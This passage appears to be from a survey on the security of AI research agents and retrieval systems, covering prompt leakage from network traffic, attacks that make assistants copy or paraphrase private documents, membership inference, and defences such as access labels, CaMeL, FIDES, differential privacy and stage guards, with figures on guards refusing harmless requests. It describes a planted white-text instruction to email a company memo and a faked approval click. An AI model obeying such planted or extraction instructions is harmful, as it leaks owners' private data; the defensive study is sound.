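Encryption hides the text of an agent's searches from internet providers, but not which servers the agent contacts or when. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a provider could learn from the servers and timing alone.

A research agent visits between 70 and 140 domains, in a pattern and at a speed unlike a person's occasional browsing. The analyst's agent might contact several robot makers, then a company register, then law firms that write about mergers. The researchers recorded the server addresses and timings for real users' search queries and for queries from invented users, then tried to reconstruct each prompt.

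They report recovering over 73% of the prompts' "functional and domain knowledge", on a scale they designed to compare the original prompt with the reconstruction. This means the reconstruction usually captured much of what the user wanted and the subject of the request, not that it recovered 73% of the words. By combining several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 traits of an invented user with high accuracy. The attack still worked when they saw only part of the traffic or when other traffic was mixed in.

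The study covers agents that run on a user's own machines, which some organisations choose for privacy. Running an agent locally keeps the prompt and files away from an AI company, but the agent's page requests leave from the organisation's own network. A hosted agent's requests leave from the vendor's servers, mixed with those of other customers. The analyst's internet provider would then see little more than a connection to the vendor, but the vendor could read the prompt.

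## How much of a private collection can users extract, and can that be limited?

The thefts described so far depend on an outsider's hidden instruction or someone observing the system's searches. Users with ordinary accounts can also take private text just by asking a system about the documents it reads.

Suppose the forklift company gives its dealers an assistant that answers questions from its repair manuals, service records and accident reports. The company wants dealers to get answers without letting anyone copy the collection. A rival who gets hold of a dealer's account could try any of the following.

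| Attack | What the rival asks | What the rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | A question about brakes, with an instruction to repeat the source text | Pages of the manual, word for word |
| Extraction of facts in other words | Many ordinary questions about brakes | The manual's contents in the assistant's wording |
| Membership inference | A question that only one accident report could answer | Evidence that the company holds that report |

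### Getting the system to copy its sources

Because the model receives the retrieved passages along with the user's question, the user can tell it to repeat them. An attacker's query includes text about a subject, such as brakes, to make the retriever fetch passages on it, and an instruction to make the model repeat them. The attacker then moves on to another subject.

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested extraction from a collection of 1,165 Wikipedia articles using ten open models. Nine scored above 70 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the output matched the retrieved text. The researchers also tested versions of four of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The training raised the score by 66 points on average.

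They then attacked custom GPTs, some of which answer from files their makers have uploaded. In March 2024, they extracted private text from all 25 GPTs they picked, with at most two queries each, although the 2025 conference version describes the success rate only as near-perfect. With 100 queries, they copied about 32,000 words (41%) of a 77,000-word book and about 47,000 words (3%) of a 1,569,000-word collection.

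Newer models still copy their sources. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six published attacks with 200 queries each. Their main measure compares the number of different passages leaked with the most that the queries could have fetched:

Leakage = different passages leaked / (k × N)

N is the number of queries and k is the number of passages retrieved for each. If k were 5, 200 queries could retrieve at most 1,000 passages, and a leakage of 88% would mean that 880 of them leaked. That could be most of a small collection or less than 1% of one with 100,000 passages.

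The table gives the leakage for two of the attacks on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. PoR, from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), uses an open language model to automate the attack and explores the collection by keyword. RAG-Thief uses leaked text to write its next queries.

| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoR | 88.3% | 83.2% | 6.8% |
| RAG-Thief | 44.4% | 3.3% | 64.4% |

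An operator who tested DeepSeek-V3 only with PoR would wrongly conclude that it was fairly safe.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that leakage is roughly the product of two rates:

Leakage ≈ coverage × copying rate

Coverage is the number of different passages the queries retrieve, as a share of the same maximum. The copying rate is the share of queries that make the model reproduce retrieved text. When PoR attacked GPT-5.1 with a collection of scientific texts, coverage was 49.0% and the copying rate was 88.5%. Their product is 43.4%, close to the measured leakage of 45.4%. Coverage hardly changed between models, so the differences in leakage came mainly from how often each model followed the instruction to copy.

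Models that were better at following instructions also tended to leak more. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't help here, because the instruction comes from the user.

A long answer has more room for copied text, but the evidence that longer answers leak more is indirect, because it comes from an experiment that varied the length of the input rather than the output. Qi, Zhang and colleagues gave a model between 128 and 4,096 tokens of retrieved text, and it reproduced more when it received more. For the same total amount, a few long passages leaked more than many short ones. A research agent retrieves far more text than a chatbot does, so its reports may well be easier to exploit, but these results can't show by how much.

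### Rebuilding documents from ordinary answers

A rival can extract information without asking for copies. He could ask the dealers' assistant how often to replace brake pads, what wears them out, and which models have had brake failures, then combine the answers. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes this as implicit extraction. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what the collection covers, which one harmless question may reveal.

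Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared one such attack, IKEA, with five that tell the model to copy. They used four collections: medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. They measured how much of a collection each attack reached by dividing the number of different records retrieved by the total retrieved, including repeats.

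IKEA scored 24.5% on average without any defence. At that rate, 200 queries that each fetched three records would yield 147 different records out of 600. DGEA scored highest on this measure, at 60.9%. It computes strings of tokens designed to retrieve passages unlike those it has already extracted.

Two more tests used medical records in Chinese and Vietnamese. The last column in the table shows how much the answers overlap word for word with the retrieved text.

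| Collection | Attack | Different records reached | Copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | DGEA | 51.0% | 53.4% |
| Chinese | IKEA | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| Vietnamese | DGEA | 39.5% | 99.0% |
| Vietnamese | IKEA | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The IKEA attack reached many records but copied almost none of their text, which Qi, Sahu and colleagues treat as a weakness. It is one for an attacker who wants to republish a novel, but an accurate paraphrase is just as useful to a rival who wants to know which brakes fail. The benchmark also compares the meaning of the answers with the meaning of the records, but it doesn't count how many separate facts an attacker could piece together, so the damage from IKEA remains uncertain.

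### Finding out whether a document exists

In membership inference, an attacker who has a document, or knows roughly what it contains, tries to find out whether it is in the collection. Even the existence of a document can be secret. If a company's assistant gives details that appear only in a due-diligence file on a small robot maker, the company is probably thinking of buying the robot maker. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose answers reveal that a patient's record is in a hospital's collection.

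The attack is defined as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the collection. The attacker asks the system a question, sees the answer and the document, and guesses whether the document came from the collection. Blind guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who regularly does better has learned something about the collection.

An attacker could ask about a detail that appears nowhere else. *KFS-RAG* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) mentions a subtler attack from 2025, which uses the similarity in meaning between texts and the perplexity of the output. Even a refusal can reveal the answer, because "I can't discuss the Leeds accident report" confirms that the report exists.

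Neither *LeakDojo* nor the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues measures whether an attacker can find out which documents a system holds, so a system could do well on both and still reveal this.

### Permissions, query limits and filters

The most dependable protection is to search only the documents that the user has a right to read. If D_u is that part of the collection, the system computes:

y = G(q, R(q, D_u))

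No question can then extract a forbidden document, because the model never receives one. If the system searches everything and instructs the model to keep some of it secret, the protection depends on the model following that instruction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG systems, lists failures of internal access control among the ways data leaks. For example, someone may have shared a folder with the whole company by mistake, and an assistant that searches the folder makes that mistake much easier to exploit.

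Reports can also expose information to people who aren't allowed to read the sources. The analyst's agent can use the purchase memo because she is allowed to read it. If she then sends the report to the sales team, the memo's permissions don't automatically apply to the sentences based on it.

Permissions also can't stop bulk copying when every user has a right to some answers from the whole collection, as with the dealers' assistant, but the operator can limit the number of queries. Qi, Zhang and colleagues extracted about 470 words per query from their larger collection. At that rate, copying all of it would take at least 3,300 queries. A limit of 50 a day would stretch this to more than two months, unless the attacker has several accounts. The limit wouldn't stop a rival from getting a single price with one good question.

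Filters can act before, during or after retrieval. Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested a filter that uses a language model to reject suspicious queries. It blocked most attacks that told the system to copy text but was ineffective against the IKEA attack, whose questions resemble ordinary users' questions.

Another defense discarded retrieved records whose similarity to the query fell below a threshold. This cut DGEA's reach from 60.9% to 24.0%, because its token strings don't closely resemble any record. IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, but it may not have found more records, because the score is divided by the total number retrieved, which the filter also reduces. Stricter thresholds stopped nearly all the attacks but also removed many records that honest users needed.

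Another option is to tell the model to summarise its sources. On the Vietnamese records, this lowered DGEA's copied text from 99.0% to 12.9%. The attack still reached 41.0% of the records, about as many as before, so the defence mostly changed the wording of the output.

### Why a filter for copied text misses paraphrase

An output filter blocks an answer if it is too similar to the retrieved passages. One common measure of similarity, ROUGE-L recall, is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both the answer and a passage in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the passage's length. *LeakDojo* counts a query as successful if this score is above 0.5 for any retrieved passage. Suppose a filter uses the same cut-off, and a passage in the collection contains the invented sentence in the first row.

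| Text | Words matched in order | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "The board approved an offer of 40 million dollars for Birch in May" | 13 of 13 | 1.00 |
| "Directors agreed in May to bid $40m for Birch" | 2 of 13 | 0.15 |

The second sentence reveals the buyer's decision, the price, the target and the month, but the filter lets it through. Its longest match is only two words, "for Birch" or "in May", because the two phrases come in the opposite order.

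A filter could instead use embeddings to compare meanings. But an honest answer should also match its source in meaning, so a filter strict enough to catch the second sentence would block many answers that dealers are entitled to, unless it could also identify which facts are secret.

### Giving the model facts instead of passages

KFS-RAG, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues presented in August 2026, limits what the model can repeat by replacing the retrieved passages with a short statement of facts. It works in four steps:

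1. A small model, GPT-2, drafts an answer from the passages. The system notes which words in the passages the model paid most attention to while drafting, and keeps three candidates.
2. It removes each candidate in turn and measures how much harder the draft becomes to predict. The candidate with the largest effect becomes the keyword.
3. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, extracts the facts connected with that keyword, up to a fixed length.
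4. The main model answers from those facts alone.

A user who tells the system to repeat its sources now gets a few facts instead of whole passages. The researchers tested the system with Llama 3 8B as the main model. The table shows results for general questions. The first three measures were taken under attack. Answer quality is how much the system's answer overlaps with the correct one. For comparison, "random facts" replaces the chosen keyword with a random word.

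| | Copied text | Similarity of meaning | Passage recovery | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 0.889 | 0.901 | 70.8% | 0.141 |
| KFS-RAG | 0.232 | 0.721 | 21.0% | 0.140 |
| Random facts | 0.243 | 0.679 | 20.7% | 0.063 |

KFS-RAG reduced copied text by about three-quarters without lowering answer quality, but similarity of meaning fell by only a fifth. The similarity score overstates how much meaning remains, since a version that output only the keyword still scored about 0.42. Even so, the extracted facts clearly keep part of the passages' meaning, as they must to answer the question.

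Random facts leaked about as little, so the protection comes mostly from giving the model less text. The choice of keyword affects answer quality.

On questions that need facts from several passages, answer quality fell from 0.593 to 0.474. Extracting more facts improved these answers but also increased leakage. The method added about 0.6 seconds to a six-second answer in the researchers' timing test.

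A ten-page report needs many facts from many passages, so it is more like the harder questions. The tests covered only single questions, and a user could collect a different fact with each one. KFS-RAG makes extraction slower than copying whole passages, but it does not limit the total amount a user can extract.

### Limiting the influence of one document

Differential privacy does set such a limit. It requires a system to behave almost the same way whether or not any one record is in its data. Let M be a system that makes some random choices, and let X and X′ be two collections that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

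P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one record can make an output at most about 1.11 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Lower values give stronger protection. The formula applies to every possible output, including ones that an attacker has worked hard to produce, so it covers extraction as well as membership inference.

The formula's protection depends on what counts as one record, which could be a document, a paragraph, or everything about one person. If a record is a document and the purchase plan appears in a memo, six emails and a budget, the formula limits what each document reveals but allows all eight together to reveal much more.

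For RAG, Arzanipour and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each document's similarity score before the system picks the closest *k*. They argue that the answer is then private too, because nothing computed from a private result can reveal more than the result does. They report no experiments, and the argument fails if the retriever hands over the documents themselves. Suppose that the noisy retriever picks the purchase memo 30% of the time when the memo is in the collection. When the memo isn't there, it picks it 0% of the time. The definition then requires:

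0.3 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

So δ must be at least 0.3, which is far too large to be useful. Random retrieval protects a document only when it isn't retrieved. To protect a document the model reads, the system has to limit the document's effect on the text.

### Adding privacy one token at a time

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, do this for long text. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. InvisibleInk compares the scores with and without the private text:

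1. It runs the model on the request and the text written so far, without any private document, to get a public score s₀(y) for each token y.
2. It runs the model again for each of B private documents, one at a time, to get the scores s₁(y) to s_B(y).
3. It subtracts the public score from each private score and clips the difference, so that anything above C becomes C and anything below −C becomes −C.
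4. It averages the clipped differences, adds them to the public score, and picks a token at random according to the resulting probabilities.

s(y) = s₀(y) + (1/B) × Σ clip(sᵢ(y) − s₀(y))

P(y) ∝ exp(s(y)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is and is usually close to 1.

Suppose the system writes from ten of the forklift company's documents, with C = 1 and τ = 1. Only the purchase memo makes "Birch" a likely next word, raising its score by 7. Clipping reduces this increase to 1, and averaging over the ten documents reduces it to 0.1. "Birch" becomes about 1.1 times as likely relative to words whose scores haven't changed. If all ten documents raised its score by at least 1, it would become about 2.7 times as likely. The text can therefore reveal information that many documents share, but can hardly reveal information found in only one.

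An earlier method by Amin and colleagues clipped the whole score, which also reflects the model's general knowledge of language. The differences vary about a tenth as much as the full scores, so InvisibleInk can clip them tightly without distorting the text.

Ordinary systems avoid strange words by choosing only among the top-scoring tokens. Doing this with the private scores would break the privacy guarantee, because one document could make a token go from impossible to possible. InvisibleInk instead uses the public scores to pick the top tokens, then adds those just below the cut-off, usually about ten.

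Vinod and colleagues tested the method by generating imitation hospital discharge summaries of up to 500 tokens, with δ at 0.000001. They used TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters. The quality score, MAUVE, compares the generated texts as a group with the real ones.

| Method | Private documents per text | ε | Model runs per token | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private documents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 68.6% |
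| InvisibleInk | 31 | 1 | 32 | 69.2% |
| InvisibleInk | 7 | 10 | 8 | 72.0% |
| InvisibleInk | 31 | 10 | 32 | 75.0% |
| Amin and colleagues | 127 | 10 | 128 | 70.1% |

InvisibleInk did better than the earlier method and used far less computation. But the model scored 68.6% without any private documents. At ε = 1, the private documents made no clear difference, and at ε = 10 they added between three and six points.

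MAUVE also doesn't measure factual accuracy. A made-up discharge summary can be useful for research if it resembles real ones in general, but the analyst needs the right price for a particular robot. When the privacy budget is too small, InvisibleInk falls back on what the model would have written without the documents. The text stays fluent, so she might not notice that it no longer draws on her company's files.

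The operator also needs access to the model's scores, which generally means running an open model. The guarantee assumes a fixed list of documents, one of which could be blank. In a RAG system, removing a document lets another take its place, so the choice of documents would need protection as well. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out that, in general, differentially private RAG gives much worse answers unless several documents contain the same information.

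### Why length matters

Every token that depends on the private documents reveals a little about them, and these amounts add up. InvisibleInk counts them with zero-concentrated differential privacy, a version of differential privacy whose cost, ρ, is easy to add. For a text of T tokens:

ρ = T × C² / (2B²τ²)

A standard formula converts the total into ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Suppose each token adds 0.001 to ρ, and δ is 0.00001. For 100 tokens, ρ is 0.1 and ε is 0.1 + 2√(0.1 × 11.5), or about 2.2. The table extends this calculation to longer texts. Its last two columns show how far, at most, an attacker's belief that a document is in the collection could rise from 1% or 50%, ignoring δ.

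| Tokens | ρ | ε | From 1% to at most | From 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.8 | 96% | 99.96% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 20.2 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At ε = 2.2, the formula guarantees that an attacker who starts with a vague suspicion will remain unsure. At 7.8, the attacker could become nearly certain. At 20.2, roughly the value for a ten-page report, the formula guarantees almost nothing. These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

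Several short texts use as much of the privacy budget as one long text of the same total length if they draw on the same documents. Ten answers of 100 tokens have a total ρ of 1, just like one answer of 1,000 tokens. A company that promises a certain ε would have to add up the privacy loss across all its users, because they could share their answers, and stop using the documents once the budget had run out.

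The operator can keep ε at 2.2 for a longer text by using more documents, which reduces each document's influence. With C and τ both at 1, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22 documents, 1,000 tokens need about 71, and 5,000 tokens need about 158. The model also has to run once per document for every token. The forklift company is unlikely to have 158 documents about one small robot maker, and if it did, the report would take roughly 159 times as many model runs as an ordinary report.

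Some of what the analyst wants conflicts with differential privacy, whatever the report's length. The purchase price may appear in only one memo, and a system that properly protects each document can't reliably report it. Citing the memo would also reveal that it exists, however carefully the system generated the preceding sentence. Differential privacy works better for statements based on many records, such as which faults dealers report most often. For the analyst's report, the company has to let the agent use the memo, and the company must then control who can read the result.

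## What can the design of the pipeline guarantee?

Training makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction but doesn't rule it out. Some designers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and they limit what a deceived model can do. Ordinary software around the model enforces these limits, so they hold however persuasive the attacker's text is.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This clearly covers emailing a company file to a stranger, but usually not putting a wrong price in the analyst's report, so a system can follow the principle perfectly and still produce a false report.

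### Two models with different powers

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request, makes the plan and uses tools such as search and email, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes values between them.

Suppose the analyst asks her agent to find the sales address on Birch's website and send a question there. The quarantined model reads the page and extracts the address, which the orchestrator stores under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then writes "send the question to VAR1" without seeing the address, and the orchestrator fills it in just before the message goes out. An instruction hidden on the page reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything.

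The design protects the plan but not the values in it. The page can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the question would then go to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on the same idea. The privileged model writes its plan as a computer program, which for part of the analyst's report might do the following:

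1. Search the web for warehouse robot prices and store the pages.
2. Have a quarantined model list the prices in those pages.
3. Have a quarantined model write a section from the list.
4. Show the section to the analyst.

No page can add a fifth step to the program. The program also specifies where each value comes from and where it goes, so software can check each transfer.

### How labels travel with the data

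Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy and enforces rules on where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft.

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other can list the people allowed to read it. When the system combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both may read the result:

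readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against two rules:

1. An action with consequences may go ahead only if it depends on trusted data alone.
2. A value may go to a group of people R only if all of them may read it: R ⊆ readers(value).

The operator can relax the first rule for part of an action. For example, the operator might require the decision to send an email and the choice of recipient to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body. Without this exception, the agent could never email anyone a summary of a web page.

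After a model reads one untrusted page, everything it writes is also labeled untrusted, and soon it can do very little. FIDES limits this by hiding a value in a variable whenever showing it to the planning model would make that model's labels more restrictive. The planner can ask a quarantined model about the hidden value and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. The rules may then let the planner act on the answer, because a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction.

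### Tracing the analyst's report

Suppose the analyst's agent uses this design and finds a planted page about the robot market. The page gives last year's market growth as 60%, when it was really 15%. It also contains an instruction, in white text, for AI systems to email the company's purchase memo to an outside address.

| Data | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase memo | Yes | Analyst, finance director |
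| Planted page | No | Anyone |
| Report based on both | No | Analyst, finance director |

If only the quarantined model reads the page, the instruction has no effect. But suppose the planner opens the page itself, follows the instruction and calls the email tool to send the memo. The software blocks the call under the first rule because the planner has read untrusted text. The second rule would also block it, even if someone had mislabelled the page as trusted, because the outsider isn't on the memo's list of readers.

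The labels also stop the ZombieAgent trick of spelling out a secret by opening ready-made web addresses. After the planner reads the memo, everything it produces, including its choice of address, inherits the memo's label. Opening the address would reveal that choice to the site's owner, so the second rule forbids it.

However, the guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers only direct flows of data. Someone who sees the order of the agent's actions may still infer a little about the private data behind them. The researchers considered a stronger guarantee but found it too restrictive, because it would essentially ban the agent from taking any action visible to outsiders once it had used anything private.

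Nothing in the pipeline's design keeps the false growth figure out of the report. The quarantined model copies the figure accurately from the page, and the report goes to the analyst, who is allowed to read it. The figure is labeled "untrusted", but so is every correct figure from the web. A rule that kept untrusted data out of the report would limit it to information from her company's own files.

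### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. In the main tests, the agent ran on GPT-4o and the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

| Design | Successful injections |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 |
| Ordinary agent that first discards tools it doesn't need | 20 |
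| FIDES with its rules switched off | 21 |
| FIDES | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text from the planner prevented most of the attacks, but only the rules stopped them all.

The zero depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A real company has to work out for itself where attacks could appear. If a colleague saves an outsider's attachment to the shared drive, the system may label it as the company's own document.

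The researchers also corrected the AgentDojo benchmark's scores by hand, judging that none of the three attacks it had counted as successful against FIDES was real. One category they excluded was attacks that change text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. That exclusion is reasonable in a test of actions, but it also covers attacks that put a false sentence in the analyst's report.

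The next table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than the simpler protected agent, but far fewer than the unprotected one. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or did not query the quarantined model when it could have. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the simpler protected agent grew from 8 points to 16.

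Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably handle the variables better. But a better model doesn't necessarily prevent the drop in completed tasks. In the forgery tests by Choi and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5.2 with strict data tracking still failed more than half of the ordinary tasks it could complete without it.

Some of the failures occurred because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is supposed to prevent. The analyst would have the same problem if she asked her agent to follow a supplier's instructions for requesting a quote.

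### Why research doesn't fit a fixed plan

These guarantees are strongest when the agent makes its whole plan before reading anything untrusted. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of actions completes it whatever the data turns out to be. If A(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task with data d, and D is all the data the agent might encounter, this means:

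⋂_{d ∈ D} A(d) ≠ ∅

"Send me my three latest emails" meets this condition, but "Find out what buyers dislike about these robots and investigate anything serious" does not, because the agent can't know in advance whether to look into batteries, software or nothing. The researchers counted 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks as depending on the data in this way. Most open-ended research also depends on the data like this.

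A fixed plan can include some flexibility, with steps such as "look up the accounts of whichever maker VAR1 names", but it can't change halfway through if a product recall turns out to matter more than the accounts.

Fixing the plan would also weaken attacks such as FORGE and agenda seeding, but it would stop the agent from following up an honest report of battery fires. Luo and colleagues conclude that these designs can protect actions outside the research, such as sending the report, but not the direction of the research.

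One compromise is to let the agent change its searches freely and apply strict rules only when it sends messages or changes files. This works well if the whole job uses public information, because the worst result is then a misleading report. But the analyst's agent also reads private files, and each of its web searches is a message to the search provider. Once the planner has read the purchase memo, the second rule forbids any further search that the provider could see, so the agent must either stop researching the web or break the rule.

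### Separating public and private work

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and describe six patterns for doing so. Dividing a job into public and private phases follows from their principle, though it isn't one of the six patterns.

In the first phase, the analyst's agent would research the web without access to any company files. The system would then cut off web access, load the files and write the report from them and the research. A planted page can't make the agent leak the memo in the first phase because the agent doesn't have it. In the second phase, text from the page may still distort what the model writes, but the model has no way to send anything out.

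This prevents the agent from searching the web in response to what it finds in the files. If the memo names a small robot maker, the agent can't look up that company's latest accounts. Many tasks in *MosaicLeaks* would be impossible because a private fact determines the next web search. The analyst could name the company in her original request, but the search provider would then see the name. If the agent returned to the web after reading the private files, its searches could again leak what it had read.

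The second phase is safe only if the developer has closed every route by which data could leave, including unexpected ones like the DNS look-ups from ChatGPT's container. The system would also have to remove any pictures in the finished report that load from outside servers, and perhaps turn links into plain text. Without an outside connection, the agent can't reopen a source to check a price while writing.

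### Passing on a form instead of free text

The first phase could pass on its findings in a fixed format. In a pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a second step combines the answers. They apply it to an assistant that summarises product reviews. Each review can affect only the result for its own product, so an attacker can't use a planted review of one product to tell the assistant to recommend another.

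For warehouse robots, the form might have fields for the maker, price, maximum load and battery life. If each field accepts only a number or an item from a fixed list, no field can hold an instruction. The form would also exclude "restart drift", the invented measure of quality, unless someone had added a field for it.

The form wouldn't have a field for battery fires unless someone had thought to include one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know which categories matter, and suggest letting a model propose some first. The model has to do this before it reads any untrusted pages, or an attacker could influence the proposals. The form also leaves out the explanations and disagreements that make a long report worth reading, and it accepts false prices as well as true ones.

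### Asking a person to approve

A pipeline can allow risky actions without leaving the decision to the model by asking a person to approve them, but a user who gets too many requests may stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a careful user can miss data an attacker has hidden in a message with invisible characters.

Splitting the job into phases could make approval more practical. After the private phase, the agent could give the analyst one short list of questions to look up on the web, instead of asking her to approve 80 searches separately. She would still have to notice when questions that are harmless alone reveal the purchase together, and she would have to wait for the list and read it carefully before the work could continue.

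The software must also check that the approval came from the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can read a user's email and documents. The extension waited for a click before running one of its nine built-in tasks but never checked that a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", Claude would then read the user's data without any visible sign.

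### Guards at each stage

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, a system that restricts the agent less. It uses language models to check the request, the plan, the sources and the finished report.

The guards for the request, plan and report rate each problem from 1 to 3. A rating of 3 stops the work or, for a plan, may trigger replanning instead. For lower ratings, the guard rewrites the problematic part. The source guard scores each page for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. If it flags a page as malicious, the page gets the lowest score and a warning tag but still goes to the model that writes the report. If a guard has low confidence in its decision, it prompts the user for input.

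The researchers tested the system on 828 harmful and harmless requests. They took many from existing safety benchmarks and added others that were badly worded, wrongly formatted or so large that they could overload the agent. The table shows how often the system defended successfully and how often it refused harmless requests.

| Model | Successful defence, no guards | Successful defence, with guards | Harmless requests refused, no guards | Harmless requests refused, with guards |
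|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 54.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.7% | 58.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 32.4% | 53.7% | 13.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 57.4% | 15.7% | 6.2% |

The guards raised the defence rate by 16.5 points on average, and for four of the five models they also reduced unnecessary refusals. But the defence still failed in about four cases out of ten. A stronger guard helped somewhat. With o4-mini as the research model, replacing the o4-mini guard with GPT-5 raised the defence rate from 53.7% to 62.5%.

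Most of the improvement came from checking the request. When the researchers added the guards to o4-mini one at a time, the request guard contributed 12.7 of the 21.3 points and the source guard only 1.7. On the more favourable of two measures, the source guard's detection rate ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the model. The paper's text gives 29% as the best result, but its table lists 35% for GPT-5.

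DeepResearchGuard is therefore mainly a defence against users who ask for harmful reports. The test provides much less evidence about whether it protects an honest analyst whose sources contain planted text, but the source guard is weak, so she would probably get little protection. The guards are also language models, so an attacker can try to deceive them. Running them on every request, plan, source and report makes the pipeline slower and more expensive.

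Willison is suspicious of commercial guardrails that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade.

### Solved or only contained?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection the way developers can prevent SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models don't have separate channels for instructions and data, so the same fix isn't available. The centre advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead.

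*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, ranks prompt injection first among risks to applications that use language models. In its 2025 entry on prompt injection, OWASP says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. It recommends giving the model as few permissions as possible, separating outside content from instructions, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

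The two organisations broadly agree, though the centre is more openly pessimistic about a complete fix. Both positions are consistent with the zero that Costa and colleagues reported, because FIDES blocks certain actions that a deceived model might take but doesn't prevent the deception itself. A company can therefore get a strong guarantee that its agent won't email the purchase memo to a stranger, provided the labels are right and every transfer goes through the checks. It can't get the same guarantee for the growth figure in the report.

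Most users can't redesign their agents. Willison says that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only if they never give the same agent all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The analyst could research the robot market in one session without company files, then save the results and combine them with the memo in a separate tool with no web access. She would have to do any follow-up searches herself.

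## Can manipulation be found after the report is written?

No pipeline design keeps every planted claim out, so some will reach finished reports. The analyst can look for them by checking whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether that sentence is true. Software can do the first check fairly reliably and the second with some errors. The third needs evidence from outside the cited page.

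### Does the source exist?

Language models sometimes invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses that ten models and research agents cited in answers to 100 research questions. When a page didn't load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as fabricated if it didn't.

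| System | Addresses that didn't load | Fabricated addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
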